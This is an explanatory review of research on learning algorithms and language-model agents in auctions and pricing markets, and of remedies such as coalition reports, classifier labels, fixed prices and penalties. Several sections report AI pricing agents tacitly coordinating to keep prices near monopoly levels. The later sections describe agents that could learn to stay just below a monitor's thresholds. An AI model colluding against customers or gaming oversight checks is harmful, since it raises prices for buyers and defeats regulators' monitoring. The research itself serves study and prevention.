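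Banchio and Skrzypacz designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They capped bids at 0.95, slightly below the item's value of 1, so even a bidder that tied at the top made a small profit. Under those rules, a bid of 0.05 is strictly worse than 0.95, whatever the rival does. Once nobody bids 0.05, a bid of 0.10 is also strictly worse than 0.95, and repeating this step eliminates every bid except 0.95. If bidders could also bid 1.00, no bid could be eliminated this way, because every bid earns zero against a rival that bids 1.00. Capping bids just below the value works only because the two bidders value the item equally. It would not help with bidder 8, which has no profitable way to beat bidders 10 and 9.

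Kolumbus and Nisan show that the problem occurs when bidders have unequal values. They analysed two bidders that use exponential weights in repeated second-price auctions. In their simulation, one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5, so honest bidding would give a price of 0.5. The bidder with the higher value learned to win every time, but it paid only about 0.27 on average.

In the proof, the weaker bidder often bids close to 0.5 at first, so the stronger bidder often loses when it bids less and soon learns to bid above 0.5. From then on the weaker bidder never wins. Every bid earns it zero, so its algorithm stops changing the probabilities of its bids. These probabilities stay spread across bids from 0 to 0.5, with somewhat more weight on the higher bids, which won a few early auctions. All bids above 0.5 are equally good for the stronger bidder, so it ends up using them equally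 often.

The same indifference gives people a reason to enter false values into their own bidding software. Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and faces an agent bidding for someone who values it at 0.5. If the user enters 0.4, the agent loses. If the user enters 1, the agent learns to win every auction and pays about 0.27, which leaves a profit of about 0.13 each time. The item goes to the person who values it less, so the outcome is inefficient as well as bad for revenue. Honesty is the dominant strategy for whoever submits the bid in a single second-price auction, but not for a person who instructs a program that will learn over thousands of auctions.

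Kolumbus and Nisan found that first-price auctions avoid this problem. They proved, for a large family of learners that includes exponential weights, that if the bids settle into a stable pattern, the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays close to the other's value. Users then gain nothing by misreporting to their agents. Banchio and Skrzypacz found the opposite ranking of auction formats for Q-learners, so a seller who knows only that the bidders are learning algorithms can't tell from these results which format to choose.

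Second-price auctions are more vulnerable to collusion when agents can pay one another. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that such payments make competition between learners for a single item unstable. The bidder with the highest value can offer each of the others a tiny sum to bid zero, then win at a price of zero. A tiny sum is enough because the others would have lost anyway. Bidders who can do this are much closer to the rings that coalition reports were designed for.

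More exploration would help. Kolumbus and Nisan recount an earlier result in which all bidders learn their dominant strategies after a long initial period of bidding at random. In the table, random bids by bidders 10 and 9 would sometimes bring the price down to 6 or 3, and bidder 8 would see how much profit it loses by bidding low. But bidders 10 and 9 would lose units they could have bought at a profit, and the seller would be the one to benefit from bidder 8 bidding more honestly.

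### Missing even a strictly dominant strategy

Even without ties, Q-learners can fail to adopt a strategy that is strictly better in every case, as Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. In their simplest game, two players each have 2 dollars and decide whether to put the money into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.8, each gets 3.60 when both contribute and 2 when neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets 1.80 and the other gets 3.80. Keeping the money is always better, yet Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds contributed much of the time.

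Banchio and Mantegazza call the cause spontaneous coupling. While both players contribute, they occasionally experiment and find that keeping the money pays more, and eventually one of them switches. This lowers the other's payoff, so it switches too. Both now keep their money in nearly every round, and their estimates of what that pays fall quickly. They rarely try contributing, so their estimates of what it pays still reflect the rounds when both contributed. Before long both return to contributing at about the same moment, and neither contributes alone for long enough to learn how badly that pays.

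More frequent random experiments would break the cycle. If both players start with the same estimates, lasting cooperation is impossible in the mathematical version of the model once the rate of experiments reaches 1 − √((2 − g)/g). When g is 1.8, this threshold is about 67 percent, but researchers usually set the rate at 10 percent or less.

The same thing can happen in second-price auctions. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that could enter auctions for three search keywords, one for each advertiser's brand and one neutral. The advertisers bid honestly whenever they entered, and a Q-learner chose only which auctions to enter. Bidding on the rival's brand keyword adds to an advertiser's expected profit whether or not the rival bids on it too, so entering all three auctions is dominant. More than half of the 50 runs ended that way. In 18 runs, however, each advertiser learned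 to leave the other's brand keyword alone, which doubled its expected profit from 0.3 to 0.6 a round. A colluding bidder 9 stays out of the two-unit sale for a similar reason, but these advertisers had no deal and sent no payments. Honest bidding rules did not prevent this coordination because it happened through the choice of which auctions to enter.

These results complicate Nisan and Zerah's explanation of why their theorem does not apply to Q-learners. The advertisers' algorithms could not remember what the rival had done, so they could not have learned to avoid provoking a reaction, as the pricing algorithms did. In a simple pricing game, Banchio and Mantegazza find coupling even among learners that give no weight to future profit. A learner can therefore keep choosing a dominated action either because it gives weight to future profit or because its estimate of that action is out of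 date.

Out-of-date estimates can be remedied. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that a learner of this general type finds its dominant strategy if it updates its estimates of all actions at the same speed. It can do so if it knows, after each round, what every other action would have earned. They propose that the auctioneer supply this information as a menu of the outcomes the bidder could have had by reporting differently. The menu is also the most private message that supplies it. In the two-unit sale, each bidder's menu is a single price, which is 8 for bidders 10 and 9, and 9 for bidders 8 and 1.

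The menu does not remove the problem of ties. If the dominant strategy is only weakly dominant, the proof must also assume that rivals keep playing every combination of their actions with at least some small probability. Without that variation, bidder 8 would receive the same price of 9 after every auction and learn only that all its bids up to 8 would have earned nothing. The remedy also relies on bidders whose software uses the menu to correct its estimates, and a bidder that profits from low prices has little reason to install such software.

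### How much the auction format matters

The experiments so far each fix most features of the market and vary a few. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) varied many at once to see which matter most for revenue. In the first of its six experiments, Q-learners competed for an item worth 1 to each of them, in 1,024 runs of 100,000 auctions. The runs varied ten settings, including the auction format, the number of bidders, the learning rate and the discount factor.

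Averaged over all these settings, the auction format had little effect on revenue, which was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones. Chance could easily explain that difference. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by about 21 percent of its average, 28 times the effect of the format. Rawat's bidders could bid their full value, so the experiment allowed the ties that Banchio and Skrzypacz had excluded. That may explain part of the weaker second-price result, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

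Rawat estimates that raising the discount factor, which measures the bidding agents' patience, from 0 to 0.95 lowered revenue by about 0.13 in first-price auctions and about 0.05 in second-price auctions. Second-price rules therefore reduced the effect of patience but did not remove it. This result is some of the better evidence for relying on honest bidding rules because it covers many versions of the algorithm, including some that could remember the previous winning bid.

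The format mattered more for other kinds of software. Second-price auctions earned more with contextual bandits, which learn the most profitable bid given the information they have, without estimating any effect on later rounds. Rawat's estimates imply that first-price revenue was lower by about 21 percent of the average under one such algorithm and by about 9 percent under another. With budget-pacing programs, which spread a fixed advertising budget over many auctions, first-price auctions brought in about 9 percent more under one pacing method and 25 percent more under the other.

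The argument for honest bidding does not cover pacing programs. Honesty is the dominant strategy for a bidder that wants profit and can afford whatever it wins. A pacing program has to make a budget last, so it will bid below its value even in a second-price auction, and some of Rawat's programs tried to maximise the value of what they won rather than their profit. Rawat warns that the resulting low bids look like collusion in the data but call for the opposite choice of auction format. Rawat measured revenue but did not examine why the algorithms bid as they did, so the experiments cannot show how much of any shortfall was due to coordination.

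Competition raised revenue in all six experiments, and in the four without budgets it mattered more than any algorithm setting. It also reduces the damage from bidders that have no reason to be honest, as Kolumbus and Nisan expect for advertising auctions with many participants. Suppose bidder 8 has stopped learning and its bids are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Each winner of the two-unit sale then pays about 4 on average. With two such bidders, the price is the higher of their bids, which averages about 5.3. With nine, the price averages 7.2, close to the competitive price of 8.

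## The case that tacit coordination leaves no coalition to report

Second-price rules keep some learning agents competitive but not others. Coalition reports may not fix the failures, because an agent that has joined no coalition can truthfully name only itself. If the low bids come from such agents, the seller learns nothing by asking about partners, and the auction works as it would without the reports.

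### What an honest agent would report

In Chen and Micali's theory, members of a coalition maximise their joint profit, so bidders who merely benefit from one another's restraint are not a coalition. Chen and Micali want a bidder to reveal its partners only "if he is indeed colluding with someone else". Agents that coordinate tacitly do not meet that condition, because each holds back when, from what it has learned, doing so increases its own profit.

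Agents that coordinate tacitly name nobody else when they honestly report their coalitions, so their reports don't conflict and the auction becomes an ordinary second-price auction. Aryal and Gabrielli point this out for bidders who bid competitively. It also holds for bidders who don't, because the seller learns about coalitions from the reports, not the bids.

Suppose bidder 9 has learned to stay out of the two-unit sale. Bidders 10 and 8 win the units for 1 each, and the seller collects 2 instead of 16. Bidder 9's bid is false, but its coalition report is honest, and so is bidder 10's. The seller would have earned more if bidders 9 and 10 had been a coalition and reported it, because they would have paid 9 for the two units.

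An agent that cares only about its own profit needs a reason to stay out, since bidder 9 could have made 1 by bidding honestly. Repeating the sale can provide that reason. Suppose the sale takes place every day and bidders 10 and 9 take turns staying out, but both return to honest bidding for good if either bids on its day off. Bidder 10 makes 9 on each day it bids, and bidder 9 makes 8. They average 4.5 and 4 a day, compared with 2 and 1 under honest bidding. At the start of a day off, the rotation is worth 9γ / (1 − γ²) to bidder 10, where γ is its discount factor, and honest bidding from then on is worth 2 / (1 − γ). The rotation is worth at least as much if γ is 2/7 or more. For bidder 9, the threshold is 1/7. Neither bidder pays the other or gives any weight to the other's profit.

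The seller could ask a wider question, such as which other bidders each bidder relies on to hold back. But the fines work only for bidders who share a goal. If each bidder pursued its own profit, the fines would reward bidder 9 for denying whatever bidder 10 reported about it.

So coalition reports cannot help if agents coordinate in this way. Whether they do so without instructions is an empirical question, and most experiments on it involve sellers who post prices.

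### Fear of punishment or failure to explore

Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published the standard demonstration in 2020. It used two Q-learners that sold similar products and stored both sellers' prices from the previous round.

In this market, production costs 1 a unit, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price earn 0.337 each per round. If one cuts its price to about 1.66 and the other does not, the seller that cut earns 0.412, a gain of 0.075. If both then charge the competitive price, each earns 0.223 a round, 0.114 less than before the cut. A single round at the competitive price is enough to make the cut unprofitable for a patient seller.

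A Q-learner can learn the consequences of a price cut without being programmed to know them, because its estimate of the cut's value includes the value of what usually follows. The rival can learn that a low price pays better than a high one just after it has lost customers. According to Lee (2026) in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Calvano's algorithms learned to punish a deviation and then return to the high price.

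Other economists suspect that many of these high prices are mistakes. Lee recounts that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, and separately Arnoud den Boer and colleagues, showed that outcomes that look collusive can arise because algorithms explore too little. A seller that has rarely tried a low price while its rival charges a high one may never learn that doing so would be profitable. The two explanations differ on how the rival would respond to a price cut. If the rival would punish the cut, the seller is right to keep its price high, but if the rival would barely respond, the seller is forgoing profit, as the Q-learners in Banchio and Mantegazza's experiments did when their estimates went out of date.

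Some evidence favours the sceptics. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained pairs of pricing algorithms and found no credible threats, meaning punishments that a seller would find worthwhile to carry out. They also found that two Q-learners trained separately, then matched with no further learning, could earn less than competitive sellers would. The Q-learners' earlier success had depended on the particular partner each had trained with.

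Theory suggests that mistakes cannot fully explain tacit coordination. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) study two sellers that understand their market and never communicate. Each chooses an algorithm, a rule that sets its own price in response to the rival's. The algorithms react quickly, and the sellers can revise them only at random times. With two possible prices and standard profit functions, the only equilibrium outcome is monopoly pricing. With more prices, in every equilibrium both sellers still earn more than they would under competition.

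The dispute matters less for coalition reports than elsewhere. A seller that avoids cutting its price for fear of a price war has no partner to name, and neither does one that never discovered that a cut would be profitable. But the cause does affect which other remedies might work. Better information about missed profits can correct a mistake, but it would give a seller that rightly expects punishment no reason to change its price.

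### Language models as sellers

Luo and colleagues report that Calvano's algorithms took about 1.5 million rounds to settle. At one price change every 15 minutes, the pace they take from Amazon's repricing tool, that is about 43 years. Language models are already trained when they are deployed, which removes this obstacle.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in the same kind of market. In each of 300 rounds, each copy received its production cost, up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own plans from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention cooperation, describe how customers respond to prices, or identify the competitor as a computer. The copies could influence each other only through their prices.

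The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they warned the model against actions that undermine profitability, and in the other, they reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Average prices over the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level in both versions. With the profitability warning, they were much higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and joint profits came close to the monopoly maximum. An owner could write either version without intending collusion.

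Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war contributed to high prices. Among more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this worry affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds of completed runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence such as a warning that drastic price cuts could start a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices than they had with their original plans. In the unaltered runs, agents tended to answer a rival's cut with lower prices for several rounds, though the response faded over time. These results are some of the best evidence that expected punishment, rather than poor exploration alone, can keep prices high.

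Researchers still dispute how general the result is. In a later version of their study, Fish and colleagues report that it holds for GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, and that they found similar behaviour in first-price auctions. Luo and colleagues used similar instructions with several smaller models from OpenAI and Google and could not reproduce the result. Without any earlier history, their GPT-5 mini agents charged the competitive price unless the run happened to start at high prices. But GPT-4 was no longer available to them and they allowed only four prices, so their study is not a direct test of Fish and colleagues' result.

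Lee's experiment suggests that tacit coordination depends heavily on the model. In each market, four sellers competed for 200 rounds. Each seller was run by a low-cost model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with its reasoning at the lowest setting. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee ran 20 markets for each of 11 combinations of models and measured the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured in the last 50 rounds. The table shows the results for six of the combinations.

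| Sellers | Average price | Share of the profit gap captured | Markets near monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 17 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 16 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 5 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 4 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 19 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 3 of 20 |

GPT's figure is negative because prices in most of those markets drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, not because the sellers competed. The model was GPT-5 nano, which mostly went straight to the competitive price in Luo and colleagues' two-seller tests. Those tests capped prices at the monopoly level, whereas Lee's sellers could charge up to 5, so how harmful the model looks can depend on the prices it is allowed to charge.

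Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. Sellers made more profit in markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers than in markets with four of either, while markets with one seller from each model were close to competitive on average. Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than the other models' average opening prices, and tended to settle highest. In mixed markets its partners then priced a few cents lower and took more of the sales. Of the three models that coordinated, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least from it. A coalition could have compensated the seller that kept prices up, but these agents had no way to do so and no instruction to care about one another's profit.

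Fear of punishment does not fully explain pricing in Lee's markets either. After round 30, Gemini and Claude responded to a rival's new undercut by lowering their own prices in the next round only about one time in five. A seller that cut to 1.50 while three rivals stayed at 2.05 would have earned 0.34 in that round instead of 0.20, so some of these agents were probably passing up profitable cuts. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at the opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The word "cooperative" in an agent's notes is therefore weak evidence of a working arrangement and even weaker evidence of a coalition.

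Whether language models keep prices high also depends on how firms set them up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied pairs of sellers with identical products, where the cheaper one gets every customer, which makes high prices especially hard to maintain. Models that chose a price every round from a full record of both sellers' prices still kept prices high. Prices moved towards competitive levels when both models instead received a summary of their own profits and chose, every 25 rounds, how often to charge each possible price. When the researchers paired models with different set-ups, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

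The same experiments show that most older algorithms coordinate much less in this market. Bichler and colleagues matched seven standard learning algorithms in every possible pair for 10 million rounds. One of them, UCB, favours prices that it has tried only a few times. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices, but two UCB sellers stayed near the highest price allowed. So the evidence supports only the claim that some widely available software coordinates under ordinary settings, not that learning software does so in general.

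More sellers make coordination harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of agents running a small DeepSeek model took 195 rounds on average to reach lasting high prices.

High prices took 208 rounds to take hold with three sellers and 542 with four. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* describes ten runs with five sellers, and high prices did not take hold within 1,000 rounds in any of them. Lee's four-seller markets mostly settled within 30 rounds when they settled at all, so the number of sellers doesn't reliably predict how long settling takes unless the model is also known.

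These experiments assign the software to the sellers. A firm choosing for itself might prefer an algorithm that exploits cooperative rivals, and coordination might then collapse. Luo and colleagues tested this by treating the choice of software as a game. Each of two sellers picked a type of pretrained pricing policy and how fast it would keep learning. The policy then faced an opponent it had not trained with. The researchers looked for pairs of choices that neither seller would want to change.

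In one stable pairing of Q-learners with equal costs, both sellers chose policies that had colluded in training and let them adapt quickly. After 10,000 rounds, or about three months at Amazon's pace, the two captured about 70 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. When one seller's costs were 20 percent lower than the other's, that seller did better with a competitive policy, and the coordination did not last. Language-model agents came close to full monopoly profit in some stable pairings, but the tests lasted just 50 rounds, and the researchers had first given the agents a history of play against cooperative opponents. Together, the results show that separate owners, each choosing software for its own profit, can end up with high prices. They also show that unequal costs can prevent this, and inequality may also matter for bidders 10, 9 and 8.

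### Petrol stations and other real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues could not see which stations had adopted it. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the research, explains that they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. Head offices often decide whether a whole brand adopts such software, so the researchers used signs of adoption across a brand to estimate the effect on individual stations.

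Margins rose by roughly 9 percent at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but not at local monopolists. If the software had just been better at finding what drivers would pay, monopolists should have gained as well. In a sharper test from the same study, summarised by Lee, margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had.

Tacit coordination would produce this pattern, but the data do not show what the programs were doing. The stations might have used software from the same supplier, which could link them more closely than separate learners in a laboratory. Later studies add evidence but do not establish the cause. Lee cites Leon Musolff, who found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, and Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who found that faster pricing technology at some sellers raised prices at all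 of them. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing.

People can also disrupt collusion between algorithms. In the experiments reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices, and many did. The algorithms colluded when matched with one another, but little collusion remained once people were in charge, because they repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices. This discouraged others from adopting it. The researchers regard their result as a possible lower bound, since firms would be more willing to use software they believed to be collusive and profitable.

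### What the auction promised

Defenders of coalition reports can reply that none of this contradicts Chen and Micali, who promised efficiency when bidders form coalitions but did not promise competitive prices when bidders act alone. In a single auction, bidder 9 would still do better by bidding honestly than by staying out.

This defence of the theorem is correct, but whether it also supports using the auction with learning agents depends on which agent holds back. The table shows what happens in the two-unit sale if one bidder stays out, the others bid honestly and everyone submits an independent report.

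| Bidder that stays out | Winners | Revenue | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 9 | 16 | 19 |
| 8 | 10 and 9 | 2 | 19 |
| 9 | 10 and 8 | 2 | 18 |
| 10 | 9 and 8 | 2 | 17 |

If bidder 8 stays out, the seller loses 14, but the units still go to the bidders who value them most, so a government that wanted only an efficient sale would have no complaint. If bidders 10 and 9 take turns staying out, total value averages 17.5, about 8 percent below the maximum. This reduces efficiency, which the seller adopted the auction to secure, as well as revenue. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because these bidders are not playing the strategy that is dominant in a single sale.

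The defenders have a stronger argument when they question how often this would happen. Nearly all the evidence of high prices comes from sellers who post prices, and the auctions in which Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour were first-price. When every agent names only itself, Chen and Micali's auction is second-price, a format in which Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners bid competitively. But some of Banchio and Mantegazza's advertisers learned to stay out of each other's second-price auctions. Researchers have therefore shown that tacit coordination can survive second-price rules, but not that language-model bidders commonly achieve it under those rules.

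Coalition reports would help against bidders who conspire, so their value depends on how much uncompetitive bidding comes from conspiracies, which bids alone may not reveal. Aryal and Gabrielli used statistical tests to flag 15 of 413 bidders for California highway contracts whose bids did not look competitive, and in their worst case treated all 15 as a single ring. If the firms were a ring, they would have a reason to report it in an auction that asked about coalitions, but if each had learned separately to bid less aggressively, they would all truthfully report that they were independent. The state would then pay them no rent for their honesty, but it would get no protection from their bids.

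## The case for watching behaviour instead of asking

Agents that coordinate tacitly have no partners to name, but their bids are recorded. On one view, that record is all a market operator needs. The operator can look for signs of coordination and act on them, or it can choose rules under which bidders gain nothing by holding back. Neither approach depends on whether the bidders agreed to anything, which is the question that decides American cases. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, quote a judge who found it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for tacit coordination, because a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. An operator has more freedom than a court because it writes the rules of its market and sees every bid.

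### An auction that labels its bidders

Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, replace the coalition report with a prediction. They assume that the seller has a classifier, a program that sorts bidders into categories using patterns in data. Their auction sells identical units to bidders who want one each:

1. The classifier labels each bidder as a colluder or as independent.
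2. The seller sorts the independent bids and works upwards from the lowest. Looking at a bid commits the seller to a price at least that high, so the bidder who made it can no longer win. The seller continues at least until the independent bidders still in the running are no more numerous than the units. After that, it stops once it expects no further gain in total value, or in revenue if it prefers, from looking at the next bid.
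3. The seller sets one price, using only the bids it has looked at and what it knows about how values are usually distributed. Every independent bidder who bid more than the price buys a unit.
4. Bidders labelled as colluders can buy any leftover units at the same price. If too many of them bid more than the price, a lottery decides.

Suppose bidders 10 and 9 collude in the two-unit sale and the classifier labels everyone correctly. The seller then sets the price using only the bids of 8 and 1. If it looks at both bids and charges 8, neither independent bidder buys, and the pair buys both units for 16. This equals the revenue from honest second-price bidding and exceeds the 9 the seller would earn with coalition reports. If the seller stops after the bid of 1 and charges 5, bidder 8 buys one unit and the pair buys the other. Revenue is then 10, and total value is 18 instead of 19. The auction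 doesn't guarantee efficiency, but the pair can't influence the price, so bidder 9 can't help its partner by staying out.

Kudva and colleagues proved that if the labels are correct, honest bidding is a dominant strategy for every bidder and for the coalition as a whole. If the seller has looked at an independent bidder's bid, the price that bidder faces is too high to be worth paying. If the seller hasn't looked at it, the bid has no effect on the price. The colluders' bids affect neither the price nor the number of units left for them.

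If some labels are wrong, honesty is still a dominant strategy for the independent bidders but not for the coalition. When the classifier labels nobody a colluder, the design becomes an ordinary second-price auction, and bidder 9 can again cut the price to 1 by staying out.

Labelling an independent bidder as a colluder does more harm than missing a colluder. The seller loses an honest bid that it could have used to set the price, and the bidder has to wait for leftover units, where real colluders can crowd it out by overbidding. The lower bound that the researchers prove for expected total value reflects this difference. It starts from the expected value of a sale in which the missed colluders are absent and everyone else bids honestly, then subtracts a penalty for mislabelled independent bidders. The penalty is the number of these bidders multiplied by the expected amount by which the highest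 value among them exceeds a cut-off. In a sale of two units, the cut-off is the third-highest value among the correctly labelled independent bidders. If three independent bidders are mislabelled, the highest value among them is 9 and the cut-off is 7, the penalty is 3 × (9 − 7) = 6.

In simulations with 110 bidders and ten units, the researchers varied the share of colluders from 10 to 90 percent. At 90 percent, second-price revenue fell to 49 percent of its collusion-free level when values were spread evenly, and to 39 percent when a few bidders had much higher values than the rest. With perfect labels, the new auction kept at least 93 percent in the first case and at least 80 percent in the second.

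The new auction also did fairly well when a coin toss decided each label. The researchers compared each design's worst result on three measures: total value, revenue, and the value of the units that went to independent bidders. With coin-toss labels, the new auction never fell below 80 percent of the collusion-free level when values were evenly spread, or 57 percent when they were uneven. The second-price auction's worst results were 49 and 39 percent, and the posted price's were 24 and 38 percent. A coin toss carries no information about who is colluding, so this protection must come from the pricing rule rather than from detection.

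The theorem doesn't cover tacit coordination, because Kudva and colleagues, like Chen and Micali, model colluders as one entity that maximises its joint profit. The pricing rule could still work against it. Suppose bidders 10 and 9 have learned to take turns staying out, without any agreement. If the classifier labels both as colluders, neither can lower the other's price, so the rotation is no longer profitable. The seller can apply the rule without knowing whether they conspired, as long as it knows their bids are unreliable.

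The researchers expect sellers to learn the labels from repeated auctions, so a bidder's conduct in one auction would affect its label in later ones. Since independent bidders get first choice of the units, agents would have a reason to disguise their coordination. The proof doesn't address this because it takes the labels as given. Correct labels also wouldn't help if bidder 8 bids low only because it never wins. It is independent, so the seller would use its low bid to set the price.

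### Prices that bids cannot move

A fixed price requires neither reports nor labels. In *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, Hagen (2023) studies a buyer who wants identical units from several suppliers. Each additional unit costs a supplier more to make than the last, and suppliers may pay one another and pass units among themselves. Hagen proved that the buyer can rule out profitable collusion of this kind only by offering every supplier the same fixed price per unit and letting each supply as much as it likes.

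The proof has two steps. First, each supplier's terms must be independent of the others' reports, because if one supplier's profit depended on what another reported, the first could pay the second to change its report. Second, the terms must be equal. If one supplier received 12 a unit and another 10, the first could promise the buyer extra units, buy them from the second for 11 and keep the difference. The same reasoning applies to a seller of identical units.

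Fixed prices also remove the reward for tacit restraint. If each unit costs 5 whatever anyone bids, bidder 9 doesn't save anyone money by staying out, whether it learned to do so to avoid punishment or because it explored too little.

The drawback is that the buyer gives up control of the quantity. A car manufacturer that needs a certain number of wheel bearings may get too few, or none. The buyer also can't ensure that the cheapest suppliers make whatever quantity it needs. Hagen shows that this inefficiency remains even if colluders can't exchange money or units.

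That weaker form of collusion allows slightly more flexible rules. With three suppliers, the buyer might announce prices of 10, 7 and 5. It first offers 10. If one supplier declines, it offers the other two 7, and if only one of them accepts, it offers that one 5. A group could keep the price up only if someone stayed in and supplied at a loss, which nobody would do without compensation. But if the suppliers' costs are independent draws from the same distribution, the buyer does best by setting all three prices equal, which is again a single fixed price.

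Kudva and colleagues show that colluders can also exploit a fixed price when units are scarce. Suppose the seller charges 5 for each of its two units and holds a lottery among those who want one. Bidders with values of 10, 9 and 8 enter, and each has a two-in-three chance of winning. If bidders 10 and 9 collude with a bidder whose value is only 1, that bidder can enter too and give them any unit it wins. The price stays at 5, but the chance that bidder 8, who is honest, wins a unit falls to one in two, and the coalition's expected profit rises from 6.33 to 7.

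Another weakness appears when someone other than the seller sets the price. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, study blockchains, where a protocol sets the fee but a "miner" chooses which transactions to include. If the fee is 10 and a user would pay only 5, the miner can accept the 10 and secretly return 6, so both gain. Such deals are harder to run than they look, because a user willing to pay 20 would pretend to be willing to pay only 5. For a single user, the researchers show that the rules that withstand every deal that gives the user no reason to lie are fixed prices that are not too high.

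If a seller cuts its price after a slow sale, patient bidders can hold back and buy for less later, which makes tacit coordination profitable again.

### Penalties and published rules

An operator can also let firms set their own prices but penalize high ones. Chica and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, simulated Q-learning platforms that serve both buyers and sellers, such as video-streaming services. The algorithms colluded more when users cared more about how many others were on the platform. The researchers then added a penalty to the formula each algorithm uses to update its estimates. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, report that the penalty applied when a platform's price exceeded the market average, and that collusion fell close to zero as the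 penalty grew. But a firm that profits from high prices has no reason to build such a penalty into its own software.

An external penalty doesn't need the firm's cooperation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested one on pairs of sellers run by DeepSeek-V3.1, in the market Fish and colleagues had used. Each round, a program calculated a probability of detection from the gap between the average and competitive prices. It multiplied this by the seller's accumulated overcharges and deducted the result from the seller's profit. The agents saw only the reduced profit, not the formula.

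The study compared this penalty with a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored, and with a third seller that chose prices at random around the competitive level. The table shows the average price over the last 50 rounds, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The two columns are for the two sets of instructions that Fish and colleagues wrote.

| Intervention | Told to protect profitability | Reminded that lower prices sell more |
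|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The hidden penalty removed most of the overcharge among sellers told to protect profitability, although by the end it took less than 5 percent of their gross profit. Each figure comes from only seven runs with one model, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. The program also had exact competitive and monopoly prices to work from, which few regulators have, because the researchers had written the formula for customer demand.

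Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested penalties that the agents knew about. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much to produce of two products, and the price of each product fell as its total output rose. In an earlier study of this market, language models had divided it up, with each firm concentrating on the product it could make more cheaply. The new experiment compared having no rules, a written ban on collusion in each firm's prompt, and published rules with sanctions.

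Under the published rules, a conventional program checked output for warning signs, such as firms changing their quantities in step or one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. As a last resort, it suspended the firm for several rounds. Firms could earn credits towards lighter penalties by returning to normal competition. The design is based on the principle that, to deter collusion, the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of the sanction must at least equal the extra profit from colluding. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra 100 dollars and the program catches one case in four, the sanction has to cost the firm at least 400 dollars.

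The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using three models in six pairings. They scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the levels expected if each firm only maximised its own profit for the round. The average score was 3.1 with no rules, 3.0 with the written ban and 1.8 with sanctions. Severe market division, a score of 4, occurred in 50 percent of runs with no rules, 44 percent with the ban and 6 percent with sanctions. The ban seemed to increase market division between two copies of GPT-5 Mini, whose average score rose from 2.9 to 3.6. The two experiments suggest that a warning in the prompt may help a little, but agents respond more reliably to lost profit.

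The threat of sanctions was not enough to deter firms, however. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one penalty. It also monitored the same specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to score the results. A firm could learn to stay just below the thresholds and still restrict its output, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Total profit was 16 percent lower with sanctions than with no rules, but some of that fall may come from the fines rather than better prices for customers.

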